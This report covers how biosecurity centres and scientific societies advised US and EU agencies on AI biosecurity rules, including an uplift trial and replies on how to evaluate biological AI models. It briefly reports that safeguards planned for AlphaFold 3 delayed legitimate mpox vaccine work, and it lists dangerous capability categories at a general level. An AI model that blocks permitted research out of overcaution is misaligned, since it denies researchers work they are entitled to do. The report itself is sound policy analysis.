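# What scientific societies and biosecurity centres have told governments about AI biosecurity rules, and what came of it

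## Who writes to governments, and what a consultation can do

AI biosecurity rules are the guidance documents, funding conditions and codes that governments use to try to keep artificial intelligence from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Since 2023 the United States and the European Union have asked outsiders for advice on such rules. Scientific societies, universities and research centres that work on biological threats have replied with letters, comments on drafts and joint statements.

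Few AI biosecurity rules in the United States have the force of a statute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties governs biosafety and biosecurity, apart from a programme that covers certain dangerous agents and toxins. Congress has also not given any agency broad authority over AI. Officials have worked mostly through voluntary guidance and conditions on research money, which leave the government with much weaker obligations to the people who write to it than issuing a regulation would.

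### From a model's output to a living organism

Two kinds of AI model are at issue. A general-purpose AI model handles many kinds of task. It is usually a large language model, which has learned from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions on almost any subject, including how to grow viruses. A biological AI model, or biological design tool, learns mainly from biological data such as DNA and protein sequences, and it predicts or designs new ones. The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, when it asked for views on such models in NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024). Its examples included protein design tools, genome assembly tools and automated laboratory platforms.

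Language models and biological models raise slightly different worries. A language model might talk an untrained person through a procedure that normally takes years to learn, and specialists call this gain in ability "uplift". A biological model might produce something no expert would have thought of, and NIST officials named more virulent pathogens and agents that evade existing biosecurity measures. *AIxBio*, a web page from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, says governments should at a minimum address the return of dangerous viruses that are extinct or survive only in laboratories, and the creation of new pathogens able to start a pandemic.

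In every case the model's output is only information, and a biological model returns a string of letters that stands for a sequence. Someone must then order the DNA from a company or print it on a benchtop machine, build a working agent from it, and test whether the agent does what the model predicted. The Congressional Research Service also says that a design's usefulness and danger are predictions until somebody has synthesised and evaluated it, and that some designs will not be viable.

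SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research institute RAND studied transcripts from a 2025 trial that measured how much AI helped novices with laboratory work. The models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, so more than a lack of hands-on skill held the novices back. Newer models may well give better advice.

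Since a design has to pass through a laboratory, governments can step in at several points: the model, its training data, the order for DNA, and the experiment. Outsiders have advised governments on all of them.

### What each route obliges a government to do

The simplest route is the request for information (RFI), a public notice in which an agency asks for views. An RFI commits the agency to little. In its 2024 notice, NIST promised to consider every relevant reply that arrived by 3 December 2024 and to post the replies online unaltered. It did not promise to answer them, and wrote only that responses "may inform" the institute's approach to evaluating and reducing biological risk. Other agencies use similar terms. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, asked for views on its AI strategy. The Missouri Department of Health and Senior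 Services' *Request for Information*, a copy of the call, describes all submissions as voluntary. The US National Science Foundation (NSF, 2025) had each respondent agree that the government could reuse the reply to draw up a national plan for AI research.

Outsiders can do more with a draft, because they can comment on the agency's own wording and anyone can compare it with the final version. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) that it had considered public comments from a window that opened in 2020 and lasted more than 120 days. NIST published two successive drafts of its guidance on the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a non-profit partnership of academic, industry and government members, backed the later draft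 in its *Response to RFI on NIST AISI's Draft Document* (2025) and asked NIST to work with scientists on the particular risks of specialised biological tools. Agencies that issue voluntary guidance have no general legal duty to answer such comments.

The European Union gave outsiders a larger role in drafting. For its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the European Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts as chairs, who wrote successive drafts and took comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups. These participants joined the discussions but had no vote on the text. Signing is voluntary, but AI companies that sign can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, so its wording carries more legal weight than ordinary voluntary guidance.

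At a listening session, officials hear speakers in person or on a call and do not have to reply. Unless someone publishes a transcript or summary, there is almost no public record to compare with a later rule.

Anyone can send a government an open letter uninvited, and the government has no duty to respond. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports in *Open Letter* (2026) that life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials released a letter to Congress on 3 June 2026 calling for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

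US law does require a narrow kind of consultation. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that wants the public to fill in a new form must first invite comment on it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Proposed Data Collection Submitted for Public Comment and Recommendations* (2024) invited comment on a form for DNA suppliers to attest that they followed the government's screening framework, but not on the framework itself.

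### Regulations, and why grant conditions escape the comment period

US agencies normally make binding regulations through a stricter procedure, "notice and comment", under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. According to Sheffner, a legislative attorney at the Congressional Research Service, the agency publishes a proposed rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and lets the public comment. After reviewing the comments, it may publish a final rule, which generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later.

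Here agencies must consider and respond to significant comments, as the Supreme Court held in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). Levin explains in the *Yale Law Journal Forum* that courts had long treated this obligation as part of asking whether a rule was arbitrary, whereas the Supreme Court described it as a procedural duty under the Act itself. A commenter whom the agency ignores therefore has grounds to challenge the rule in court.

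The prospect of a court challenge gives a comment much of its force, and it favours those who can afford lawyers. EDGI's *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted*, an account of practice at the Environmental Protection Agency, notes that industry and large environmental groups, the parties able to challenge a rule in court, write extensive comments. Agencies must respond to comments but need not agree with them. They respond particularly to new data and analysis, but a final rule rarely differs drastically from the proposal.

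Congress also exempted some agency actions from notice and comment. ACUS's *The Good Cause Exemption* (2024), a draft report for the federal body that studies agency procedure, notes that taking comments can be slow and expensive. Agencies may skip the step for interpretive rules, and for "good cause" in cases such as a natural disaster or a public health emergency. Grants are exempt under a separate clause, quoted in JD Supra's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services Rescinds "Richardson Waiver" Policy*, which covers matters relating to "public property, loans, grants, benefits, or contracts".

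For half a century HHS, the parent department of NIH, chose not to use that freedom. In 1971 its secretary, Elliot Richardson, reasoned that the benefit of public participation should outweigh the inconvenience and delay, and the department committed itself to following the full procedure for grants as well. HHS dropped this policy, known as the Richardson Waiver, in a statement published in the *Federal Register* on 3 March 2025, according to the CM Law Library Blog's *U.S. HHS Rescinds "Richardson Waiver"*. Bloomberg Government's *HHS Cuts Public Comment Requirement for Some Agency Functions* reported that the change took effect immediately. HHS can still ask for comments on grant conditions, but the Administrative Procedure Act does not require it to.

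Much of US biosecurity policy falls into this gap. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) under President Biden's executive order on AI. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the preparedness office at HHS, describes the framework's requirements as a condition of federal life sciences funding. The two main policies of 2026, on high-risk pathogen research in July and on DNA orders in November, also work through funding. NIH told its grantees about the July policy in a short notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

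Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a researcher who fails to recognise and report forbidden work can lose current funding and all eligibility for federal life sciences money for up to five years. But the policy is limited in reach and not permanent. Officials concede in a footnote that stopping such research everywhere would take further legislation. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, similarly complains that the November DNA screening policy excludes privately funded laboratories and that a future administration can revise it.

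### Three kinds of author

Learned societies, the membership bodies of a scientific field, write on behalf of large numbers of people. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) sent *ASM Responds to RFI on Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) to NIH on behalf of more than 37,000 members. For *ASM Responds to White House OSTP RFI on American Science* (2026), the society gathered input from its members and summarised it in a letter signed by its director of federal affairs. ASM did not report in the letter how many members took part or whether any disagreed. It also wrote partly as a journal publisher when it urged the government to involve publishers in work on guidelines for authors who use AI. The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology, which sent FASEB's *RFI Response* (2025), is one step further from individual scientists because its members are themselves societies.

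EBRC resembles a learned society in some ways, but it forms positions differently. It credits its Security Working Group as an author of its 2022 recommendations on DNA screening, and its staff also consult people outside the membership. Mackelprang (2025) compiled EBRC's advice in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* largely from discussions with DNA suppliers, their customers, standards bodies and biosecurity experts. EBRC says its products do not necessarily reflect the direct views of all its members, which is sensible for a partnership that includes companies and government. An EBRC paper is therefore better evidence of what informed people in the field think is workable than of what engineering biologists as a group want.

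Universities respond through their administrations, and jointly through associations such as the Council on Governmental Relations, which works on federal policy for research institutions. The council's summary of the July 2026 policy appears on *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from the biosafety association ABSA. Administrations and associations speak for institutions, which have to do the administrative work. Under the July 2026 policy, a university whose research might fall within the restricted categories has to name a responsible official and set up a review panel of at least five qualified members. Professors may want quite different things from a rule than the offices that have to certify their grant applications.

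Biosecurity centres have no members to consult. Their staff write often, drawing on their own research. The Center for Health Security lists nine replies to federal agencies and the White House between February 2024 and October 2025, alongside journal papers on the same subjects and testimony by its experts. It speaks for itself, not for Johns Hopkins University. Because no members have to approve its position, a centre can be quick and specific, but officials cannot tell from its letter how many working biologists agree.

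### Judging whether a submission had any effect

Four questions help to separate influence from coincidence. Did the specific request come before the decision? Does the final text match it? Did the agency acknowledge it or change a draft? Were stronger parties asking for the same thing?

Dates help show whether advice could have influenced a decision. EBRC sent its advice on DNA screening in June 2025, a month after President Trump ordered a revision of the 2024 framework, so that advice cannot have prompted the decision to revise. It might have influenced particular features of the new version. Dates can mislead, though, since officials may hear an idea in conversation long before anyone files a letter.

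A match between a request and a later policy means little when the request is vague. ASM asked OSTP in January 2026 for research security guidelines written with expert input, and almost any later guidelines could count as meeting that request. EBRC asked that federal grant recipients buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that had passed an independent test of their sequence screening, with a deadline of 1 January 2026. A reader can check the buyer, the test and the date each against later policy.

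Agencies' documents sometimes show that they have considered outside views. NIST's notice of October 2024 cited a community statement on protein design, with voluntary commitments adopted by more than a hundred signatories, as a sign that scientists were already acting. HHS recorded its consideration of comments in 2023. There is some evidence from regulation that even late comments lead to changes. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in 2012 that agencies which had skipped the comment period for good cause often sought comments afterwards and frequently then amended or finalised their rules. An agency's silence after an RFI proves very little, because it has no duty to respond, but silence after a formal rulemaking would be much more significant.

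A society's influence is hardest to judge when everyone wanted the same thing. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed the June 2026 open letter on DNA screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a statement from one of the letter's organisers. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) of the Center for Health Security attributes the momentum behind screening to national security concerns in both parties, industry support for codified requirements, and biosecurity incidents. She does not list scientific societies. With such allies, a society's letter may have changed nothing, or it may have supplied technical detail that the larger players lacked. EBRC reports that NIST and outside specialists jointly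 built a test set for checking suppliers' screening, and such work can shape a standard without appearing in a public docket.

The main consultations and appeals follow in order of date, which is the day the window closed or the day a reply appeared.

| Date | Who received the advice, and on what | Route | Who wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | HHS, guidance on screening DNA orders (final version October 2023) | Comment on guidance | EBRC and others |
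| February 2024 | NIST, its tasks under the 2023 executive order on AI | RFI | Center for Health Security |
| 27 March 2024 | National Telecommunications and Information Administration, AI models that anyone can download | Request for comment | Center for Health Security |
| 2 June 2024 | NIST, risk profile for generative AI | Comment on a draft | Center for Health Security |
| 9 September 2024 | NIST, misuse of general-purpose models, first draft | Comment on a draft | Center for Health Security |
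| 3 December 2024 | AISI, chemical and biological AI models | RFI | Center for Health Security, EBRC |
| 15 March 2025 | NIST, misuse of general-purpose models, second draft | Comment on a draft | Center for Health Security, EBRC |
| 15 March 2025 | White House, AI Action Plan | Request for comment | Center for Health Security |
| June 2025 | Trump administration, replacement of the 2024 DNA screening framework | Policy paper | Mackelprang for EBRC |
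| July 2025 | European Commission, code of practice for general-purpose AI | Multi-stakeholder drafting | Companies, researchers, civil society |
| 15 July 2025 | NIH, AI strategy | RFI | American Society for Microbiology, FASEB |
| 27 October 2025 | OSTP, reform of regulations that affect AI | RFI | Center for Health Security |
| January 2026 | OSTP, the American scientific enterprise | RFI | American Society for Microbiology |
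| 3 June 2026 | Congress, mandatory screening of DNA orders | Open letter | Scientists, security experts, heads of AI and DNA companies |

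## Microbiology and biology societies on the NIH's AI strategy

On 3 June 2025 NIH asked for comments on its first AI strategy, with replies due by 15 July. The request was mostly about medicine. According to Fierce Healthcare's *NIH seeks comment on creation of first AI strategic plan*, the agency wanted advice on using AI in biomedical discovery, public health and clinical decisions, and on working with other parts of government.

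A parallel NIH request that summer did deal with sensitive data, but it focused on leaks. NIH (2025) asked how to stop generative AI tools from memorising controlled-access data, which it releases only to approved users, and revealing the data to others.

Neither request was about biological weapons, but societies could raise the subject. According to the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services, NIH welcomed input on any relevant topic. ASM discussed biological weapons in one paragraph of its letter, and the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB) did not raise them.

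### What ASM asked for

ASM posted its letter on 16 July. Of its roughly 500 words, 123 concern biosecurity, 97 data infrastructure and 69 research integrity. In the rest, ASM described how microbiologists already use AI, for instance to develop new antibiotics, and asked NIH for a continuing dialogue with scientists.

The biosecurity paragraph starts from the premise that AI currently poses a low biosecurity risk. ASM attributed this assessment to a recent report by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private non-profit institutions that advise the US government. ASM also endorsed the report's "if-then" approach, in which officials decide in advance which developments will prompt closer scrutiny of a risk.

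ASM then suggested that NIH and other federal funders work with researchers on policies to stop AI from passing sensitive biological data and knowledge to "bad actors". Its two examples were managed access, which gives data only to users whose identity and purpose have been checked, and preventing AI products from responding to prompts that pose biosecurity risks.

NIH could act on managed access fairly directly, because it already runs databases that work this way. Researchers who want human genetic data from one of its repositories must apply to a committee of federal employees, according to the National Academies report. NIH designed such controls mainly to protect the privacy of the people whose data it holds, and the report noted that NIH's genomic data policies do not address the dangers of sharing bacterial or viral data. ASM's idea would therefore use existing controls for a new purpose,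 and biologists disagree about whether that is wise. ASM did not say which data it considered sensitive or who would count as trusted, so even sympathetic officials would have had little to base a policy on.

Refusing prompts is mostly a job for AI companies, which NIH does not regulate. NIH could set conditions for models it funds, but ASM did not explain how a research funder should influence a commercial chatbot.

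The society said that funders "should consider" biosecurity policies, but it was firmer about data infrastructure and training, saying that support for them "must be a cornerstone" of the strategy. It argued that researchers are producing more biological data than ever, but that AI tools can do little with data that has not been standardised. It also wanted policies on when scientists may use AI and when they must disclose it, since surveys had found limited agreement among them.

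### The other replies

FASEB (2025) sent a much longer reply on 10 July, drawing on a report about generative AI it had completed the previous December. It recommended that NIH decide which uses of AI grant applicants must disclose, because asking them to report every use would soon be impractical. It also wanted rules for reviewers who handle confidential proposals, stronger privacy protection, respect for copyright, and training for researchers at every stage of their careers.

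FASEB did not mention biosecurity, pathogens or weapons. Its closest suggestion was that researchers should have a way to pause or halt an AI-assisted project once concerns pass a certain threshold. That resembles an if-then rule, but FASEB listed it among measures for reproducibility and trust, next to checks for bias and intellectual property problems.

Three weeks earlier, FASEB (2025) had answered a request from Senators Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich about speeding up American science. The letter's executive summary covers funding, data standards, AI transparency and support for doctoral students, but again does not mention biosecurity. The federation's membership may explain the omission. It represents 22 societies and more than 110,000 researchers in fields such as physiology, biochemistry and immunology, but its letterhead lists no microbiology or virology society.

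Specialists in computing and medical data also wrote to NIH. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2025) replied on behalf of more than 5,500 informaticians. Butler, Daescu and colleagues (2025) wrote *CRA and CCC's Response to the Request for Information (RFI)* for the Computing Research Association.

Comparable letters from virology, infectious-disease and public-health societies are hard to find. There may be none, or some societies may have written without posting their letters. Respondents emailed their replies, and NIH does not appear to have published them. The nearest example is *Comments on Request for Information (RFI)* (2025), from the Washington State Department of Health.

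### What the National Academies committee found

ASM relied on the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had called for the study, and the Department of Defense sponsored it. The National Academies appointed a 12-member committee, mostly from universities, with others from companies such as Microsoft and the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks. The committee worked without access to classified information.

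The committee asked how much AI adds to what a person could already do with other methods. It concluded that AI helps scientists most in coming up with ideas and designs. The tools do not necessarily make it easier to build and test a design, although automated laboratories might change that.

What the tools could do depended on how complicated the target was. They could already design new toxins and redesign existing ones, and the committee warned that the checks DNA suppliers run on orders might miss some of these designs. Because toxins do not spread from person to person, the committee expected any harm to stay local.

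Making an existing pathogen more virulent was harder. The tools might predict particular features related to virulence, but researchers had too little data, and virulence depends on networks of interactions that are hard to model. No available tool could design a virus from scratch, which the committee considered the ability that would add most to pandemic risk, and it knew of no dataset that could train a tool to do so.

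These limits come largely from a shortage of data, so the committee built its if-then approach around data. AlphaFold, an AI model that predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained on about 200,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment and placed in a public database. Training a model like that requires a large, well-organised dataset, so officials who watch for new datasets may get some warning of new abilities.

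If virologists assembled a large dataset linking viral genomes to records of how each virus spread, the committee's scheme would have officials look for AI models that predict how transmissible a virus is. Officials could test such models in an isolated computing environment. If a model could work out from a genome what makes a virus spread, they would watch for attempts to make existing viruses more transmissible.

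When an ability crossed a threshold that officials had set beforehand, they would assess the danger and act to reduce it. The committee took the questions for that assessment from a 2018 National Academies framework: how easy the technology is to use, whether the result would work as a weapon, what skills and resources an attacker would need, and how far others could limit the harm.

Supporters like this approach because it leaves most research alone until a specific concern arises. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity (2025)*, a blog post from the University of Virginia, contrasts it with restrictions that are based on speculation about future models and could slow work on vaccines.

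The recommendation also has weak points. The committee left the thresholds for the agencies to set, and it acknowledged that nobody can yet calculate how much data a model needs to gain a given ability. Private companies do not have to deposit their self-funded data in national repositories, so officials could miss a worrying dataset. The committee addressed the recommendation to the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, which the government replaced with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later in 2025.

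### How well ASM summarised the report

ASM told NIH that the committee had found the current biosecurity risks of AI to be low "because AI is unable to understand and interpret biological information and data". This claim is much broader than what the committee wrote.

The committee studied AI tools that learn from biological data and excluded general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The National Academies described the report as "not intended to be a threat assessment". In the summary, the committee judged each kind of design separately and did not rate AI overall. ASM uses "AI" to include chatbots, and its proposal about refusing prompts applies mainly to them. An official who had read only ASM's letter might reasonably have thought that the committee had examined chatbots and found that they posed little risk.

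The reason ASM gave is also wrong, or at least badly condensed. The committee credited AlphaFold with predicting protein structures accurately, which is a way of interpreting biological data. It doubted that AI could produce a pandemic virus because suitable data are lacking, viruses cause disease in complex ways, and the physical organism is difficult to make.

ASM was more accurate about the if-then approach, since the committee did want thresholds that would lead to protective measures. But ASM implied that regulators would develop the strategy, and neither of the bodies that the committee asked to do so is a regulator. The committee did not give NIH a part in it either. NIH appears elsewhere in the report, as a funder of data resources and of research on treatments and vaccines. ASM reported the recommendations on data accurately.

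The society's two examples of biosecurity policy are less consistent with the report. The National Academies committee thought that keeping large amounts of data out of AI training would be impractical and more likely to hinder research. Managed access is a milder measure, but the committee saw problems in NIH's existing versions. Many researchers had disliked leaving decisions about the genetic repository entirely to federal employees. NIH's All of Us Research Program, which holds genetic data from volunteers, does not let researchers take AI models trained on its data out of its computing environment. The committee therefore doubted that the programme was a suitable example for governing biological training data, though it thought others could learn from its practice of keeping data and tools in one controlled place.

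The National Academies committee also had doubts about controls on how people use AI tools. It wrote that safeguards inside design tools might be impractical and might fail to deter sophisticated attackers. It also heard from vaccine researchers who had tried to use AlphaFold 3 for work on mpox but had to wait several weeks because its developers had planned to block designs involving certain viral sequences. ASM did not mention this kind of delay, which would have affected some of its own members' fields.

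The committee's public message was more cautious than "low" suggests. In the headline of its press release *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, the National Academies called for monitoring and mitigation to protect against misuse. A committee member wrote in The Connected Ideas Project that the truth is "neither so dire nor so utopian" as the public debate.

### Has the risk stayed low?

The committee had left chatbots out, so supporting ASM's premise required separate evidence on whether chatbots help people do dangerous laboratory work. The best public evidence came seven months after ASM's letter, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

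The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, gave them all four hours of training in using AI, and then randomly assigned them to two groups. Seventy-six could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

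The participants then spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory between June and August 2025. They had to learn pipetting, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a virus and measure RNA. Together these tasks stand in for reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus they used does not cause disease. Staff gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

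The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks: cell growth, DNA assembly and virus production. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), so AI made no detectable difference. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, which was a particular problem in DNA assembly.

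The AI group showed signs of a smaller benefit. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. People with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (somewhat less likely) to 2.62 times (more than twice as likely).

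The trial was too small to settle the question because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the lower rates they saw, they had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had also made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting the project into separate tasks.

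The result supports ASM's conclusion for novices using the models of mid-2025, but not ASM's reason for it. Hong and colleagues note that leading models were by then outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and of troubleshooting experiments. But beginners could not always get correct answers out of the models, recognise wrong ones, or do the physical lab work.

The reassurance may not last, because the models' wrong answers about DNA sequences are easier to fix than a failure to understand biology would have been. The researchers point to newer specialised systems that make fewer such errors, and they expect people to get better at using AI. They warn against treating their numbers as an estimate of the worst case. The trial did not include trained biologists, who they think can make better use of AI because they can spot wrong answers and ask more precise questions.

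Companies have released considerably stronger models since August 2025. For these, officials depend heavily on tests that the developers run themselves and describe in reports called system cards. The results are hard to interpret. The National Academies committee observed that most biosecurity tests of language models measure how well a model answers scientific questions, not whether it would give an attacker accurate, usable help. No one knows what score on a multiple-choice test should count as dangerous. High scores may also overstate the danger, since models in the trial that scored very well on written tests gave beginners only modest help in the laboratory.

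The premise about design tools is also dated. The committee proposed continual reassessment because it expected the tools to change, and it last met publicly in October 2024. The Congressional Research Service reports that scientists and companies have raised concerns that current screening could miss AI-designed DNA sequences. Whatever ASM meant by "low" in July 2025, the judgement was likely to become outdated quickly, and the society set no date or condition for revisiting it.

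### What NIH did with the replies

NIH does not appear to have published its AI strategy or a summary of the responses it received. It was not required to publish either. There is no public evidence that any official considered ASM's biosecurity paragraph.

In July 2025 NIH (2025) introduced a strategic plan for data science covering 2025 to 2030. Its aims include connecting datasets across platforms and offering researchers more training in data science, which is close to some of what ASM asked for on data. The letters came too late to have prompted the plan, which NIH announced in the month they arrived and described as a continuation of its earlier data plan.

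HHS, NIH's parent department, had its own *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* by December 2025. In it, officials introduce AI as a way to free a department "bogged down by bureaucracy and busy-work", which is a different subject from the one ASM had raised.

In August 2025, NIH (2025) announced that it would align the priorities and funding of all its institutes under a unified strategy, and it may have folded its work on AI into that effort. It then opened another consultation through its *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026) on the framework for an agency-wide plan for fiscal years 2027 to 2031. Societies could reply from 16 March to 26 May 2026.

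## Testing specialised biological AI models

The National Academies committee wanted agencies to decide in advance which abilities in a biological AI model would call for closer scrutiny. AISI had already begun asking outsiders how to measure those abilities. It published a request for information on chemical and biological AI models on 4 October 2024 and allowed 60 days for replies.

NIST officials set out 23 questions under five headings. They asked how to assess models that scientists could use for good or harm, how to reduce misuse, what happens when models work together, how the models affect defences such as DNA screening, and what governments and scientists should do next. In several questions, they asked whether tests designed for language models would work on biological ones, and whether one method could cover very different kinds of model.

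Four bodies sent replies dated 3 December 2024, the deadline. EBRC's Security Working Group and other interested members produced its nine-page reply. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security sent the longest, the 32-page *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* (2024). Steph Batalis and Vikram Venkatram wrote *RFI Response* (2024) for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University. The AI industry's reply came from the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members then included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024) is mainly about what happens when general-purpose models and biological models interact.

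| Question | EBRC | Center for Health Security | CSET | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which abilities to test for | Set thresholds, then design tests around them | A short list that could help cause a pandemic | Still unclear | Those that remove an attacker's technical obstacles |
| Uplift trials | A priority | A poor fit for a biological model on its own | Informative but easy to over-read | Wanted for language and biological models together |
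| One test for all models | A common framework with specific tests | A standard suite, with tests shared within a class | Tailor tests to the model and the risk | Tests specific to the field, revised over time |
| Models in combination | Test chained models | Find out which combinations matter | Separate tests for automated laboratories | Work through threat scenarios |
| Who tests | External evaluators | Government or third parties | No proposal | No proposal |

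### Why the usual tests do not carry over

Evaluators often test a language model by counting its right answers to a bank of questions. This method does not work for many biological models, because they take in and return sequences or structures instead of sentences. EBRC added that these formats differ between biological models, so evaluators cannot simply reuse a test.

There are also far more biological models than language models to test. The Center for Health Security counted dozens of major language models but hundreds, if not thousands, of publicly available biological ones, many from university groups with little money. In a preliminary analysis, it found that developers had released most of the biological models with open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The vast majority of developers had not discussed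 biosecurity safeguards or tests.

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) looked at twelve AI developers, mostly companies, in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*. As of March 2024, only Anthropic and OpenAI, both language model companies, had published specific thresholds for biological risk, and no academic developer of a biological model had published any approach to testing.

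### Which abilities to test for

Most of the people who wrote that paper worked at the Center for Health Security, which based its reply to AISI on the method they described. They start from the outcome they most want to prevent, a pandemic or a comparable disaster among animals or plants. They then work back to the abilities that could help someone cause it, and to the data from which a model could learn those abilities. They argued that testing for every possible misuse would be an impossible amount of work, and that the restrictions that followed would block too much useful research.

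Pannu and colleagues derived the abilities from US policy on laboratory research. The policy already listed seven kinds of result that made an experiment "dual-use research of concern", meaning that others could directly misapply it to cause serious harm. These included making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to treatment. For each kind, the researchers wrote down what an AI model would have to do to produce the same result.

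In its reply to AISI, the Center for Health Security called such abilities "capabilities of concern" and listed five that a group of experts had agreed were particularly worrying. Broadly, these are designing viruses that escape immunity, designing features that help a pathogen spread, adapting animal pathogens to people, targeting particular populations, and predicting from genetic data how a disease will spread.

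Pannu and colleagues deliberately did not use a list of dangerous organisms. Biologists can now move a trait from one organism to another, so a model might help someone make something harmful that is not on any list. A list can also make officials wrongly confident that they have covered the danger. They still thought lists were useful for controlling who can obtain the organisms.

Pannu and colleagues were wary of building tests around imagined attacks, and cited an earlier National Academies panel that thought it futile to predict how terrorists or hostile states would misuse biology. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, recommended that evaluators define threat scenarios, work out where an attacker would get stuck, and test whether a model helps at those points. This method has the advantage of showing whether an ability matters, since a model might be very good at something that had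 never held an attacker back. In practice the two methods overlap, because Pannu and colleagues also compared new AI developments with a list of technical obstacles that the National Academies drew up in 2018.

CSET made a more basic objection, that asking whether a biological model could produce something harmful is uninformative because the answer is almost always yes. A model that can make proteins more stable can do so for a laboratory protein, a medicine or a toxin, because the physics is the same. A poor score on a harmful task is not necessarily reassuring either, because the model may be bad at everything.

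The Center for Health Security accepted that useful and dangerous abilities largely coincide, but thought this made testing easier. Developers already measure how well their models perform, so they could use some of those measurements as safety tests. It gave the example of ESM3, a model that works with protein sequences, structures and functions. Its developers compared two versions, one trained without sequences resembling worrying viral proteins. Both versions predicted how mutations affect proteins, and the developers checked the predictions against laboratory data like those in ProteinGym, a public collection of 217 datasets. The version trained without the viral sequences did worse on viral proteins and about as well on others.

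This example partly answers CSET, because results on the non-viral proteins show whether the model is weak in general or only on the risky task. The centre recommended that developers of models able to generate sequences or structures run the same kind of test. The test would not suit every biological model, and predicting the effects of single mutations well falls short of designing a working virus. But the data already exist, and developers know how to use them.

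EBRC did not name any abilities. It wanted AISI to develop thresholds with the scientific community, and expected that thresholds for protein models might not suit models of small molecules or genomes.

### Measuring uplift

EBRC asked the government to prioritise measuring uplift, the help a model gives an attacker, both with and without the developer's safeguards. It thought some developers would never adopt safeguards. If officials knew how much an unprotected model helped, they could judge how tightly to guard the other things an attacker needs, such as equipment and reagents. EBRC suggested starting from OpenAI's early study of language models and biological threats, though it admitted the study was too small.

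The Center for Health Security considered uplift trials the wrong way to test a biological model on its own. These trials mostly measure access to existing knowledge, but the centre was more worried about information that nobody had before, which might make the worst possible attack worse. Researchers can compare a chatbot's users with people who have only the internet, but it is unclear what a comparison group would use in place of a biological model.

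CSET's definition of uplift covered both helping people finish a harmful task faster and helping them produce something more dangerous. Under that definition, a trial with human participants could measure the danger that most worried the Center for Health Security. Researchers could perhaps compare experts using a new model with experts using older software, but they would have to ask people to design something dangerous.

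CSET was also cautious about what trials with people can prove. In a RAND study where participants planned a biological attack, differences in their expertise probably affected the results more than access to a language model did, and a written plan does not show that someone could carry out the attack. The later trial by Hong and colleagues tested laboratory work instead of written plans, but it was too small to give a clear answer.

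The replies came closest to agreement on language models that help people use biological models. The Center for Health Security cited a Microsoft evaluation in which GPT-4 gave step-by-step instructions for using Rosetta, a protein design tool. EBRC listed such help among the most urgent subjects for research, and the Frontier Model Forum asked for studies of it. Researchers could use people who have the biological model but no chatbot as a comparison group.

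### When a test creates a hazard

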